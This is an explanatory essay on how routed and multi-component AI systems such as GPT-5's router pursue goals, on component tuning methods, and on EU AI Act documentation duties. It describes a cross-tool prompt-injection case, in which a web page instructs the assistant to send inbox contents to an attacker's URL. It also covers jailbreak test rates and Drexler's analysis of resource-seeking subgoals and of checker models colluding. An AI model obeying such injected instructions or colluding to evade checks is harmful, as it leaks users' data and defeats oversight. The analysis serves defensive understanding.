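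The router also affects safety, because the two models did not perform equally well. The system card reports a test with known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. On requests about non-violent crime, the fast model gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time and the reasoning model 0.5%. If the router sent 80% of such requests to the fast model, the assistant's overall rate would be

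$$0.8\times 6.6\%+0.2\times 0.5\%\approx 5.4\%.$$

If it sent half of them there, the rate would be about 3.6%. To judge how safe the assistant was, an outsider would therefore need the test results for each model and the share that the router sends to each one. OpenAI's description of the router does not include those shares.

### A fault on launch day

The router failed almost immediately. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the "autoswitcher" had not worked for much of the day and that GPT-5 had therefore "seemed way dumber". By this account, the language models had not changed. Repeating the system card's tests on each model that day would presumably have produced the published results, even though users were complaining about the answers.

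Altman also wrote in his post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that OpenAI was changing how the "decision boundary" worked so that users would get the right model more often. The system card's description of the router, published a day earlier, fits the boundary both before and after the change, so readers could not use it to find out what OpenAI had altered.

Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that some suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routing, told her he believed, but could not confirm, that the router sometimes split a query among different models, which could produce subtle contradictions when the system joined the results.

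OpenAI responded by bringing back GPT-4o for paying users, and Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. The company soon added manual controls, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that Altman still expected most people to want the automatic mode.

### Routing for sensitive conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a second use of routing, based more on the user's state of mind than on the difficulty of the question. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. People who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering and objected.

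Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement that Willison also reproduced. He said that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. He wrote that the aim was always to give answers that followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how it intends its models to behave.

The router overrode a preference that the user had stated as explicitly as the interface allowed. There is a reasonable case for this, since someone in distress may be poorly served by the model they find most agreeable, and the company may know more than the user does about how its models respond in such conversations. The August system card had listed "conversation type" among the things the router considered, a phrase broad enough to cover emotional distress, though few readers would have guessed that it did.

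The measure behind the new rule was also unclear. In August, OpenAI had written that emotional dependency and distress were particularly hard to measure and that it was still developing its evaluations. Users could find out which model had answered, but there was no published score for judging whether the switch had helped them.

### How OpenAI scaled the router back

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for people on its free plan and its cheapest subscription, Go. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that their questions would go to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. In its release note, OpenAI gave user choice as the reason. This reason is not very persuasive, since OpenAI could have kept the automatic mode as one of the choices, as it did for people on more expensive plans.

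The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* presents the rollback as a conflict between good answers and the company's other metrics, including cost and daily users. Reasoning is expensive, and people may leave if they have to wait for it.

In March 2026 OpenAI made automatic switching less prominent for paying customers too. The menu offered Instant, Thinking and Pro, with the automatic option under a "Configure" setting, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), which reposts OpenAI's announcement. Two months later, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model for everyone, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

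By October 2026, the customer's plan largely determined which model they used. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, most paid plans use GPT-6 Sol for ordinary chat, while Free and Go use GPT-6 Luna. Reasoning levels run from Instant to Extra High, and a separate Pro option uses GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can understand this more easily than the 2025 router because the plan and the menu setting are both visible. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it hoped to merge the fast and reasoning models into one. Offering a single model at several reasoning levels is a step in that direction.

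Some models still hand work to others. OpenAI says that since September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode has been able to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, whichever the user chooses, when it needs to search or work through a harder question. GPT-6 Pro can also divide a task among several agents that work in parallel. Users can open each finished part to see the agent's intermediate steps, which the 2025 router did not show.

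Other companies sell routing as a separate product, and Zaharia and colleagues mention OpenRouter, Martian and a service from Databricks. When a company doesn't describe how its assistant works, rivals have a harder time knowing what happens inside it. William Falcon, the head of the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that outsiders could not even rule out that GPT-4 had used a router.

### Which goal a user could have read

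A simple rule shows what was missing from the published description. Suppose the reasoning model gives a satisfactory answer with probability $q_s$ at cost $c_s$, and the fast model does so with probability $q_f$ at cost $c_f$. If the company values a satisfactory answer at $V$, it should use the reasoning model when

$$V(q_s-q_f)>c_s-c_f.$$

In an invented example, the reasoning model has a 90% chance of answering a question satisfactorily and costs 1 cent, while the fast model has an 80% chance and costs 0.1 cents. Reasoning is then worth the extra cost if the company values a satisfactory answer at more than 9 cents. A company that set $V$ at 20 cents and one that set it at 5 could both truthfully say that their router spends longer on harder problems. But the first would send this question to the reasoning model and the second to the fast one, so their users would get different answers.

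Outsiders could read the weights in X's feed but not the reasons for them. For the GPT-5 router, they had a list of signals without weights. The list was enough to rule out some goals, such as using the reasoning model for everything, but not to show whether the goal was to give the best answer or the cheapest answer that users would tolerate.

According to The Decoder, the use of reasoning among ChatGPT Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24% under the router. We would expect the opposite if OpenAI had introduced the router mainly to save money on these customers. However, OpenAI had also promised to double their usage limits and make it easier to switch on reasoning by hand, so the router may not account for the whole increase. The December decision points the other way, since it moved free users to a cheaper default.

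The sceptic's view, that a system's goal is the objective of the component that picks the action, is hard to apply here because several components determine what the user sees. The router chooses a language model, that model writes the answer, and a filter may block the answer. Even if the sceptic picks the router because it acts first, the router's objective cannot be understood without the language models, because its training signals depended on how users reacted to the models' answers.

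The Model Spec comes closer to a statement of purpose for the whole assistant. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as a "living document outlining intended model behavior" and list changes made in August 2026, including clearer guidance on questions that rest on false premises. Users can check answers against the Spec, but they cannot work out from it how much OpenAI was willing to spend to improve an answer.

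### Tuning separate parts to one score

Even if a company wrote down one score for the whole assistant, it could not train all the parts on it by backpropagation. A router that switches to the reasoning model at a score of 0.50 makes the same choice at 0.40 as at 0.41, so, as with a decision tree, backpropagation has no slope to follow. The parts also pass words to one another, and words can't be adjusted by small amounts either.

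Some methods use written criticism in place of the missing gradient. Lee and colleagues describe one such method, TextGrad, in which a language model compares the system's answer with a reference and writes down what is wrong. A second model turns this criticism into suggestions for each component, and a third rewrites the components' prompts. DSPy instead tries different instructions and examples in the prompts and keeps those that raise the final score.

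Optimas relies on the learned local rewards described in the first section. Shirley Wu and colleagues require each of them to satisfy a condition called local-global alignment. Let $x_k$ be the input to component $k$, let $y$ and $y'$ be two outputs it might produce, and let $R$ be the score of the whole system's final output. The local reward $r_k$ is aligned if

$$r_k(x_k,y)\ge r_k(x_k,y')\ \Longrightarrow\ \mathbb{E}[R\mid y]\ge \mathbb{E}[R\mid y'],$$

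where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over repeated runs of the components downstream.

Suppose component $k$ turns a user's question into a search query and has two candidate queries. Running the rest of the system several times on each gives an average final score of 0.7 for the first and 0.4 for the second. An aligned local reward must rank the first query higher, even if the second reads better or is closer to the user's question.

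They train the local rewards on many such pairs. If $r^+$ is the reward for the better output and $r^-$ the reward for the worse one, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the better output's reward is higher by 2, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1. A single language model with 8 billion parameters computes all the local rewards, with a separate final layer for each component.

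The training loop then repeats the same steps:

1. The program picks a component at random and adjusts it to earn a higher local reward. For a component with a prompt, it compares a few candidate prompts. For one with trainable parameters it uses reinforcement learning, and for a simple setting it samples from the possible values.
2. It runs the whole system on a small validation set and keeps the change only if the final score rises.
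3. If it keeps the change, it collects new pairs and refits the local rewards.

This helps because most of the search happens inside one component, where trying an output takes little compute. Under certain assumptions, the loop provably ends at a point where no change to any single component would improve the system, though changing two components at once still might.

### How much Optimas improved

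Shirley Wu and colleagues tested the method on five systems. One recommended products to Amazon customers. The others answered medical questions, searched a biomedical database, answered questions that required several documents, and wrote computer programs.

| System | Before tuning | Strongest alternative | Optimas | Relative gain over alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.21 | 21.89 (REINFORCE) | 24.24 | 10.7% |
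| Medical questions | 57.46 | 67.93 (LLMSelector) | 69.13 | 1.8% |
| Biomedical search | 40.73 | 41.40 (DSPy) | 50.54 | 22.1% |
| Multi-document questions | 33.80 | 44.90 (DSPy) | 50.48 | 12.4% |
| Programming | 36.67 | 36.67 (no tuning) | 38.92 | 6.1% |

REINFORCE uses reinforcement learning to train components on the final score, and LLMSelector only chooses which language model to use in each position. Both needed about three times as much data or as many runs as Optimas.

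The gains in the last column average 10.6%, a little below the paper's figure of 11.92%. The paper calls this an improvement over the best baseline, but its figure uses weaker baselines for product recommendation and programming. Some of the tests were also small. The recommendation test had 99 customers, so Optimas made only about two more correct recommendations than REINFORCE. The programming test had 70 tasks, and Optimas solved one or two more than the untuned system. DSPy was also not quite at its best, because the researchers switched off its ability to choose examples for the prompts.

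Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. Hierarchical behaviour cloning, a rival method, trained each component to produce outputs like those that had led to good final results. It cut the multi-document system's result from 33.80 to 21.16, even though similarity to those outputs seems a sensible local score. DSPy, another rival, improved that system but made product recommendation worse.

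The researchers also measured how often each local reward gave the higher score to the output that was better for the whole system. The average was 78% of pairs, and the figure for the medical system was 65%. When they instead gave GPT-4o 20 examples and asked it to score a component's outputs, its scores agreed with the final result 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. An auditor who judges whether a component's outputs look good may do no better.

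A local reward that misranks a fifth of pairs will sometimes score a harmful change as an improvement, and the validation step is meant to catch it. But the validation set had only 20 examples. On a task where each answer is either right or wrong, one lucky answer raises the score by five points, so the loop can also accept changes that do nothing.

### Optimas needs a goal to start from

The final score $R$ comes from the user. In the multi-document system it was F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. If the reference is "Warsaw", the answer "Warsaw" scores 1. The answer "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" contains the right word, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores

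$$\frac{2\times\frac16\times 1}{\frac16+1}\approx 0.29.$$

A local reward in this system learned to score short outputs higher, and the loop then found a prompt that limited their length. This is an improvement for a quiz, but it may leave a student who wants to understand the answer worse off, even though the parts are now better aligned with the stated goal.

Shirley Wu and colleagues see this example as a strength of the method because it shows that people can interpret what a local reward has learned. They suggest changing a component's output in a specific way and checking how the reward changes. An auditor with access to the rewards could have found the preference for brevity this way, without reading thousands of answers. The auditor would still have to decide whether that preference matched what the developer had promised.

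The same applies to routing. Two of the four components in the medical system were routers, which picked a language model for each question from a list of seven. Their final score was accuracy alone, so it did not reward them for choosing a cheaper model that was slightly less accurate. A company could subtract a penalty for cost from $R$, and Optimas would align the routers with the new score. Optimas would work equally well with a score based on how many users return the next day. If OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT with such a method, an outsider would still have needed to know $R$ to say what the router was for.

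### Failures between components

Engineers can also be misled when each setting works well with the current values of the others. Gravara and colleagues varied two settings in their question-answering system: the number of passages the retriever supplied and the confidence threshold for sending a question to the cheap model. At a threshold of 0.9, most questions went to the expensive model, and five passages gave the best results. At 0.3, only the hardest questions went to the expensive model, and 15 passages gave the best results.

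So a team that had tuned the retriever could find its setting wrong after another team changed the router, even though the retriever worked as before. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that an advantage of systems like GPT-5 is that developers can upgrade one piece without disrupting the rest. This result, like the finding that better distance estimates made car detection worse, suggests that developers still need to test the rest.

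Gravara and colleagues call finding the cause of a drop in quality an open problem, because the fault may lie in any upstream component and the figures operators usually monitor, such as cost and delay, don't reveal it. Shirley Wu and colleagues give the example of a language model that misreads a question, so that the retriever fetches irrelevant text and the later tools work from the wrong inputs. To support the claim that one component's failure can spread like this, they cite *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, which studies systems in which several language models work together.

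Components that check for errors can miss them. Lee and colleagues describe research on code generation in which a single language model often missed mistakes when evaluating the code. Combining the judgements of several evaluators caught more of them.

Some failures can happen only when a system combines two components, even if each works as intended. GPT-5 could read a user's email through one tool and open web pages through another. A malicious web page or message might contain hidden instructions to copy something from the user's inbox into a web address and visit it, which would send the contents to whoever ran the site. OpenAI trained its models to ignore such instructions. It also limited the assistant to stored copies of web pages after it had used a tool connected to private data, so that it could no longer send anything out that way. Testing either tool by itself would not have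 shown why the assistant needed this restriction, because the risk arises only when it has both.

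## European law on stating what a system is for

OpenAI could describe its router in a few sentences without saying how much each signal counted. The European Union's AI Act will require more from companies whose systems it classes as high-risk, a category that includes safety components in some products and software for screening job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, a company will have to document what the system is for and what its designers made it optimise.

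### Objectives and intended purpose

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its goals. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to turn inputs into outputs such as predictions or decisions. The same article defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including what the provider specifies in instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name.

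Intended purpose is therefore very close to what earlier sections called declared purpose, and a company can't easily disown a promise in its advertising. *Recital 12*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, adds that a system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose" (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish explicit objectives, which developers encode directly, for instance as a cost function, from implicit objectives, which people can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. Implicit objectives may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The guidelines treat both kinds as internal to the system and the intended purpose as external. For example, an AI office assistant may have the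 objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its purpose is to help one department do its work. Whether it fulfils that purpose also depends on the instructions and on how the company fits the assistant into its workflow.

An explicit objective corresponds roughly to a performance function, and an implicit one to an inferred goal. But the guidelines discuss the objectives of a system as a whole and don't explain how to derive them from the objectives of its components. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

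Article 3 defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which differs from how most engineers define it. The hypothetical returns system performs badly by this definition because it keeps the shop's promise only half the time, even though its policy minimises cost.

### The technical documentation

*Annex IV* of the act lists what the documentation for a high-risk system must contain. Several of its points concern goals.

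| Point | What the provider must describe | Related sense of "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | The intended purpose | Declared purpose |
| 2(b) | "what the system is designed to optimise for" | Performance functions or a system-level measure |
| 2(c) | How software components feed into each other | How local scores combine |
| 2(g) | Tests, metrics and potentially discriminatory impacts | System-level measure |
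| 3 | Accuracy for particular groups and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Part of the inferred goal |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Fit between measure and purpose |

Point 2(c) covers software components in general, so it would include hand-written rules such as Uber's one-second delay before hard braking. Point 2(b) is less clear. Its reference to "the system" suggests one answer for the whole system, but the annex does not rule out a list of what each component optimises.

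### Two ways to fill in point 2(b)

The returns system would not need this documentation, because deciding refunds is not on the act's list of high-risk uses. Emotion recognition is on the list, but the act's definition covers only software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and typed messages are not biometric. If the shop instead graded the voices of customers who phoned, the system would probably qualify as emotion recognition and could then need the documentation.

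Suppose the shop then had to complete point 2(b). It could list the components' performance functions or state a measure for the whole system.

| | Component answer | System-level answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the shop writes | Vision model: fewest errors in grading damage. Language model: fewest errors in grading tone. Policy: lowest expected cost per return. | Share of returns decided according to the item's condition. Target: 95%. |
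| What an auditor can check | Both models on labelled examples, and whether any other rule would cost less | A random sample of returns, with the damage graded again by hand |
| Result | Everything passes | About 50%, far below the target |
| What the auditor still doesn't know | Who gets the refunds | Why the system fails |

The system-level answer is easy to test. If the shop really decided 95% of returns correctly, the probability that an auditor would find ten or fewer correct decisions in a random sample of 20 is

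$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{20}{k}\,0.95^{k}\,0.05^{20-k}\approx 1.1\times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 90 million. Checking 20 photographs would therefore be enough to reject the claim.

A single accuracy percentage can also hide the problem. Suppose 90% of returns came either from angry customers with damaged goods or from polite customers with undamaged ones. The system would score 90% and look nearly acceptable, but it would refuse every polite customer with a broken kettle. An auditor would find this by separating the results by tone as well as damage. Point 3 requires accuracy figures for specific groups, but without the component answer, which shows that the system grades tone, the auditor would have little reason to treat polite customers as a group.

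The component answer is also more informative if the auditor has the shop's estimates of how often each kind of customer escalates a complaint. With those estimates and the cost of a refund, the auditor could work out every decision without looking at a log. But the estimates describe customers rather than objectives, so the shop could reasonably argue that point 2(b) does not cover them.

A sceptic who identifies the system's goal with the policy's objective would write "minimise cost" under point 2(b). That entry would be accurate, and the annex's other required entries would make it more useful than it would be alone. Under point 1(a), the document would also state the system's purpose as refunding only damaged goods. Recital 12 allows the objective and the purpose to differ, but under point 4 the shop would have to explain why cost is an appropriate measure for a system with that purpose,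 which would be difficult.

The customer with the kettle would probably never learn of this, because the act gives authorities access to the documentation but does not require companies to publish it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the act, also allows bodies that enforce fundamental rights to request documentation through the authority that supervises the market. Systems intended to place targeted job advertisements are on the high-risk list. If Meta's ad delivery fits that description, an equality body investigating it could ask for the company's account of what the system optimises instead of relying mainly on test advertisements.

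### Where a model ends and a system begins

The shop may have rented its vision and language models from two vendors, so it may be unclear who must describe what. The act gives separate duties to the makers of models and the providers of systems. Recital 97, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when developers add other parts, such as a user interface.

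Makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must also document them. Annex XI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires a description of what "the model is designed to optimise for", almost the same words as in Annex IV. For a language model, an accurate description might be that its developers first trained it to predict the next word and then to give answers that people rate highly. A regulator could not learn from this that a shop uses the model to decide who gets a refund.

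The line between model and system is also hard to draw. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies selected from 896 academic records and searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Most official definitions derived from the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, whose revisions had made the ambiguity worse. As a result, it can be unclear whether a company has modified a model or only the parts around it, and therefore which duties it has.

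Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its architecture and trained parameters, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, the prices that lead the policy to favour angry customers in the returns system would be outside both rented models. But the proposed wording describes a system with one model, so anyone applying it to a chain would still have to decide whether the chain is one system or several.

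Two cases from Sun and colleagues show why the distinction between a system and its components matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because it found that the components they had added brought out the behaviour. In Italy, the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The regulator accepted a change to the system although its original complaint concerned a component, and Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained embedded in the model.

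### Who answers for the whole

The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for documenting it, even if other companies made every component. Under Article 25, a company also becomes the provider if it puts its name on another firm's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

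The article also requires a written agreement between the provider and the suppliers of any models, tools or other components. The agreement must set out the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Omnibus explicitly added models to the list and made breaches of these duties subject to fines.

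These rules should help with problems a supplier knows about. They would help less with the update to the returns system's language model, because the vendor might see no failure to report when its own test results had improved.

Some influences on a system do not come from a supplier. Facebook's job ads reached different people depending on what rival advertisers bid, but those rivals do not supply Facebook with components, so Article 25 would not require any agreement with them. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues more broadly that real AI supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the act suggest.

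### Article 27 and the ranking of feeds

Social media feeds mostly fall outside the rules for high-risk systems, because the list has no general entry for recommender systems. Article 27 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms, other than small companies, to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms must use plain language, identify the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance and describe any options users have to change the parameters.

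Article 27 requires a different kind of disclosure from X's code release of August 2026. A platform must give reasons, which X's table of weights lacks. It does not have to publish numerical weights, so a reader could not use its terms to calculate which of two posts would rank higher. A company that lowers the weight of replies to retain users should, in principle, give a different explanation from one that lowers it to reduce quarrels.

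Both companies might write that they rank posts by expected interest because they want the feed to be relevant. Article 27 does not require them to attach the test results behind that choice, so users could not tell them apart. Annex IV requires much more evidence, but mainly benefits regulators. Under Article 27, the public gets a general account and has little to check it against.

Enforcement on this point began with online shops. The Commission opened proceedings against AliExpress in March 2024 and Temu in October 2024, partly over the transparency of their product recommendations. In June 2025 it made binding commitments from AliExpress that covered its recommender systems. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other failings: misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers'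 access to data. Data access still bears on goals, because researchers need data to compare a feed's behaviour with the company's explanation.

The Omnibus gives the Commission power under the AI Act to supervise AI systems embedded in very large platforms. One authority will therefore be able to examine a platform under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

### A later start

Providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to complete Annex IV. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the requirement was originally due to start in August 2026 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, and in August 2027 for systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by other EU laws. The Omnibus moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

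Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from the requirements until their designs change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption suits a product that stays the same, but its effect on a chain of components depends largely on what counts as a significant design change. A vendor could replace one model with another that has the same types of input and output, changing the system's behaviour but not its documented design.

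The European Commission notes that the rules for general-purpose models already apply. For now, a firm that supplies a language model may have to document what the model optimises, while the company that builds a recruitment system around it has no such duty for the whole system. Because of the delay, the requirement applies first to components, where this information reveals least about the finished product.

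Robots will come under separate rules. The Omnibus moved the EU's machinery law into a group of product laws that already included those for cars. Products covered by these laws are mostly not directly subject to the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. These must reflect the Act's provisions on technical documentation, among others, but need not reflect Article 25. The manufacturer of a robot with a planner from one company and an action model from another might therefore have to describe the whole system without the same right to information from its suppliers.

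The legislators blamed the postponement partly on late technical standards. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into practical steps, and regulators presume that a company following it complies with the law. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on the AI Act. The original deadline was April 2025, but the first public consultation on a draft, which covered quality management, began only in October 2025. In July 2026, the Omnibus still described the preparation of standards as delayed. The Omnibus also provides for further standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product laws.

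Without a standard, a provider can still comply, but Annex IV then requires it to describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead. Providers can therefore interpret point 2(b) in their own way. A standard could settle the interpretation by requiring both a list of component objectives and a measure for the whole system.

### Whether companies should have to state an objective

Stating a system's objective can expose a poor choice of measure before anyone collects results. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, describe healthcare algorithms that predicted patients' costs without bias, but whose operators used the predictions as a proxy for how ill people were. Minority groups had less access to care, so less money was spent on them, and the algorithms could make them appear healthier than they were. Testing the cost predictions would not reveal this problem,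 but a reviewer who saw "predict cost" next to "identify the sickest patients" could at least ask whether cost was a good measure of illness.

In *Signs for Ethical AI*, Garcia-Gasulla, Cortés and colleagues (2020) propose extending such information to the public through visual signs, modelled on traffic signs, for the AI services inside a website or application. More detailed information would be available to people who want it. Each service would keep its own stated purpose even when developers combined several into one product. They consider "develop and improve products" too vague to count as a purpose. In the returns system, a sign for tone analysis would warn customers that their manner might affect the outcome, but not that it alone decided the outcome, because that depends on how the shop combines the services.

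Part of the case against is that a stated purpose may be hard to verify. Shen and colleagues, who examined what experts could verify under two checklists for governments buying AI, write that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not effectively provide protection." This objection is serious for a purpose such as "relevant recommendations", but weaker for the shop's 95% target. The researchers also note that it is harder to decide which records to keep when many AI components interact quickly, as in a self-driving car. Without those records, an auditor may be unable to test even a precise claim.

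Makers of general-purpose systems may not know what customers will use them for. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, traces the idea of intended purpose to product safety law and argues that it fits such systems awkwardly. France's data protection regulator, CNIL (2023), offers a partial solution in its guidance on using personal data in AI development. When the later use is not yet clear, CNIL requires developers to name the type of system and its technically feasible capabilities. It also recommends that they state the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and any functions they have excluded by design. This gives customers useful information about what a component can do, but it doesn't describe the goals a finished product will pursue.

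Companies also have an incentive to state their purposes carefully. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a regulator deciding whether a system is high-risk must first consider the purpose specified by the provider. Bertuzzi reports that some makers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses from their terms. These exclusions reduce the makers' legal duties, though they may also reflect a sensible view of what the systems can safely do. A customer who uses a system for an excluded high-risk purpose anyway becomes its provider under Article 25, and may have to document the system without the original maker's help.

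A company also can't state in advance a goal that it doesn't know about. Point 2(b) concerns what designers intended the system to optimise, but the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that implicit objectives can arise from data or from contact with the world. Facebook's engineers could have completed the documentation honestly in 2018 without mentioning that political parties would post more negative material. Regulators would need evidence from the system in use to find such effects, and Annex IV does require a plan for monitoring after release.

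The Canadian Directive on Automated Decision-Making, one of the checklists that Shen and colleagues studied, requires government departments to publish information on how effectively their systems meet the objectives of the programmes they serve. A citizen can compare those results with the declared purpose without knowing how many models the system contains or what any of them optimises. The directive covers only public administration, so it would not apply to a shop's refunds or a company's feed.

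## A proposal to build AI as services, and whether the whole has a goal of its own

European law will require providers to document what a high-risk system optimises. A large collection of AI components may have no single objective to document, even if every component has one. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that developers could build extremely capable AI as such a collection, and that the lack of a central goal would make it safer.

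### Services with bounded tasks

Drexler proposes building advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", whereas much of the earlier writing on its dangers described a single agent, far more intelligent than any person, that improves itself and plans how to reach its goals. A service performs a task of limited scope, duration and resources for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler's main example is machine translation. A translator might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and human motives to translate well, but its task ends when it has translated the text.

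Broad abilities come from combining services. One service could find out what a client wants, several could propose designs, others could criticise them, and another could coordinate the work. When clients need something new, other services develop it. The collection can therefore become steadily more capable without any service having to modify itself, and developers can test each new version before they release it.

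Engineers already build many products this way, including the AI assistants made of several models. Drexler also thought it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving. That forecast has fared less well, as developers have since gone some way towards building such systems. The planner in Google DeepMind's robots is a version of a general-purpose language model, and the leading self-driving companies have moved towards end-to-end training. But both still combine their large models with other components, so it is not yet clear whether Drexler was wrong.

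### Why a central goal could be dangerous

The safety argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Drexler recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess. Drexler accepts Bostrom's claim for goals that extend indefinitely into the future, but not for bounded tasks.

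A small calculation shows why duration matters. Suppose a system completes 90% of its tasks, and can skip one task to obtain extra memory that raises its success rate on all later tasks to 91%. Over $T$ tasks, obtaining the memory pays if

$$0.91(T-1)>0.90\,T,$$

which requires more than 91 tasks. A system that maximises its score over 1,000 tasks should acquire the memory, because it would complete about nine more. A system that engineers score on one task at a time would only lose by it.

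Drexler adds that strong optimisation can restrict a system, just as tuning a car for racing makes it useless as a bus. If the score falls when the system uses more computing resources or has unwanted effects on people, better optimisation removes abilities the task does not need and reduces side effects.

This depends heavily on those charges, which many commercial performance functions lack. A social media ranker is fairly close to a bounded service, since it orders a few thousand posts for one request and then stops. Yet in the experiment on X, the ranked feed shifted users' political priorities within weeks. Limiting each task removes a reason for the ranker to plan ahead, but the effects of millions of finished tasks can still add up. Drexler acknowledges a related danger, that services may please the people they harm, and doubts that there is an easy remedy.

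### Checking services from the outside

Drexler expects the individual components to remain opaque, but he argues that people can still understand the system at a higher level by controlling what information each component receives, what its developers train it to do and which other services it can call. A component can't pass on information that it never had, even if its messages are unreadable. An auditor could therefore still learn something about Helix, the robot control system whose two models exchange a list of numbers.

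The pattern of calls can also be evidence of a purpose. In one of his examples, an auditor would expect a system that organises food production to use services for preparing and delivering food. If it also used a service for synthesising neurotoxins, the auditor would have good reason to investigate, even without knowing how any of the services worked. The method works less well when the suspicious purpose needs only ordinary services. For example, showing a job advertisement mostly to men requires the same image classifier and click predictor as showing it to everyone.

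Another safeguard is to have services check one another. The obvious worry is that they might collude, and Drexler thinks developers can make this difficult by using many services with different histories, information and roles, and by giving them no memory of earlier decisions. Suppose a misleading answer gets through only if five critics all miss it, and each misses it 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that it gets through is

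$$0.3^5\approx 0.24\%.$$

If all five critics are copies of one model and make identical errors, the chance remains 30%. A firm that builds every role from the same language model therefore gets much less protection than it would from the same number of independent critics. Agents that keep memories and exchange messages also fail to meet some of his conditions.

### The open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he applied these ideas to systems built around large language models. An open agency resembles an organisation more than a single mind, because it divides the work of an ambitious project into separate roles. Some models generate alternative plans, others evaluate them, and people choose among the results. Other components then carry out the chosen plan in steps, while still others monitor progress.

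Suppose a city wants to reduce traffic. Several models propose plans, such as new bus lanes or higher parking charges. Critics look for errors and estimate who would lose from each plan. The council picks one, and the city tries it in a single district before going further. An outsider could read the rejected plans as well as the chosen one, and see the reasons available to the council. These records would reveal far more about the project's purpose than X's table of weights reveals about the purpose of its feed.

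The arrangement has drawbacks. Generating and criticising ten plans takes longer than acting on the first, so a company under competitive pressure may skip some of the work. The written record may also be inaccurate about what influenced the models, just as a robot's movements can depart from its plan. And each component must be safe enough for its role, although this may be easier to achieve than making one system safe when it has every ability and every means of acting.

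### How narrow parts could form an agent

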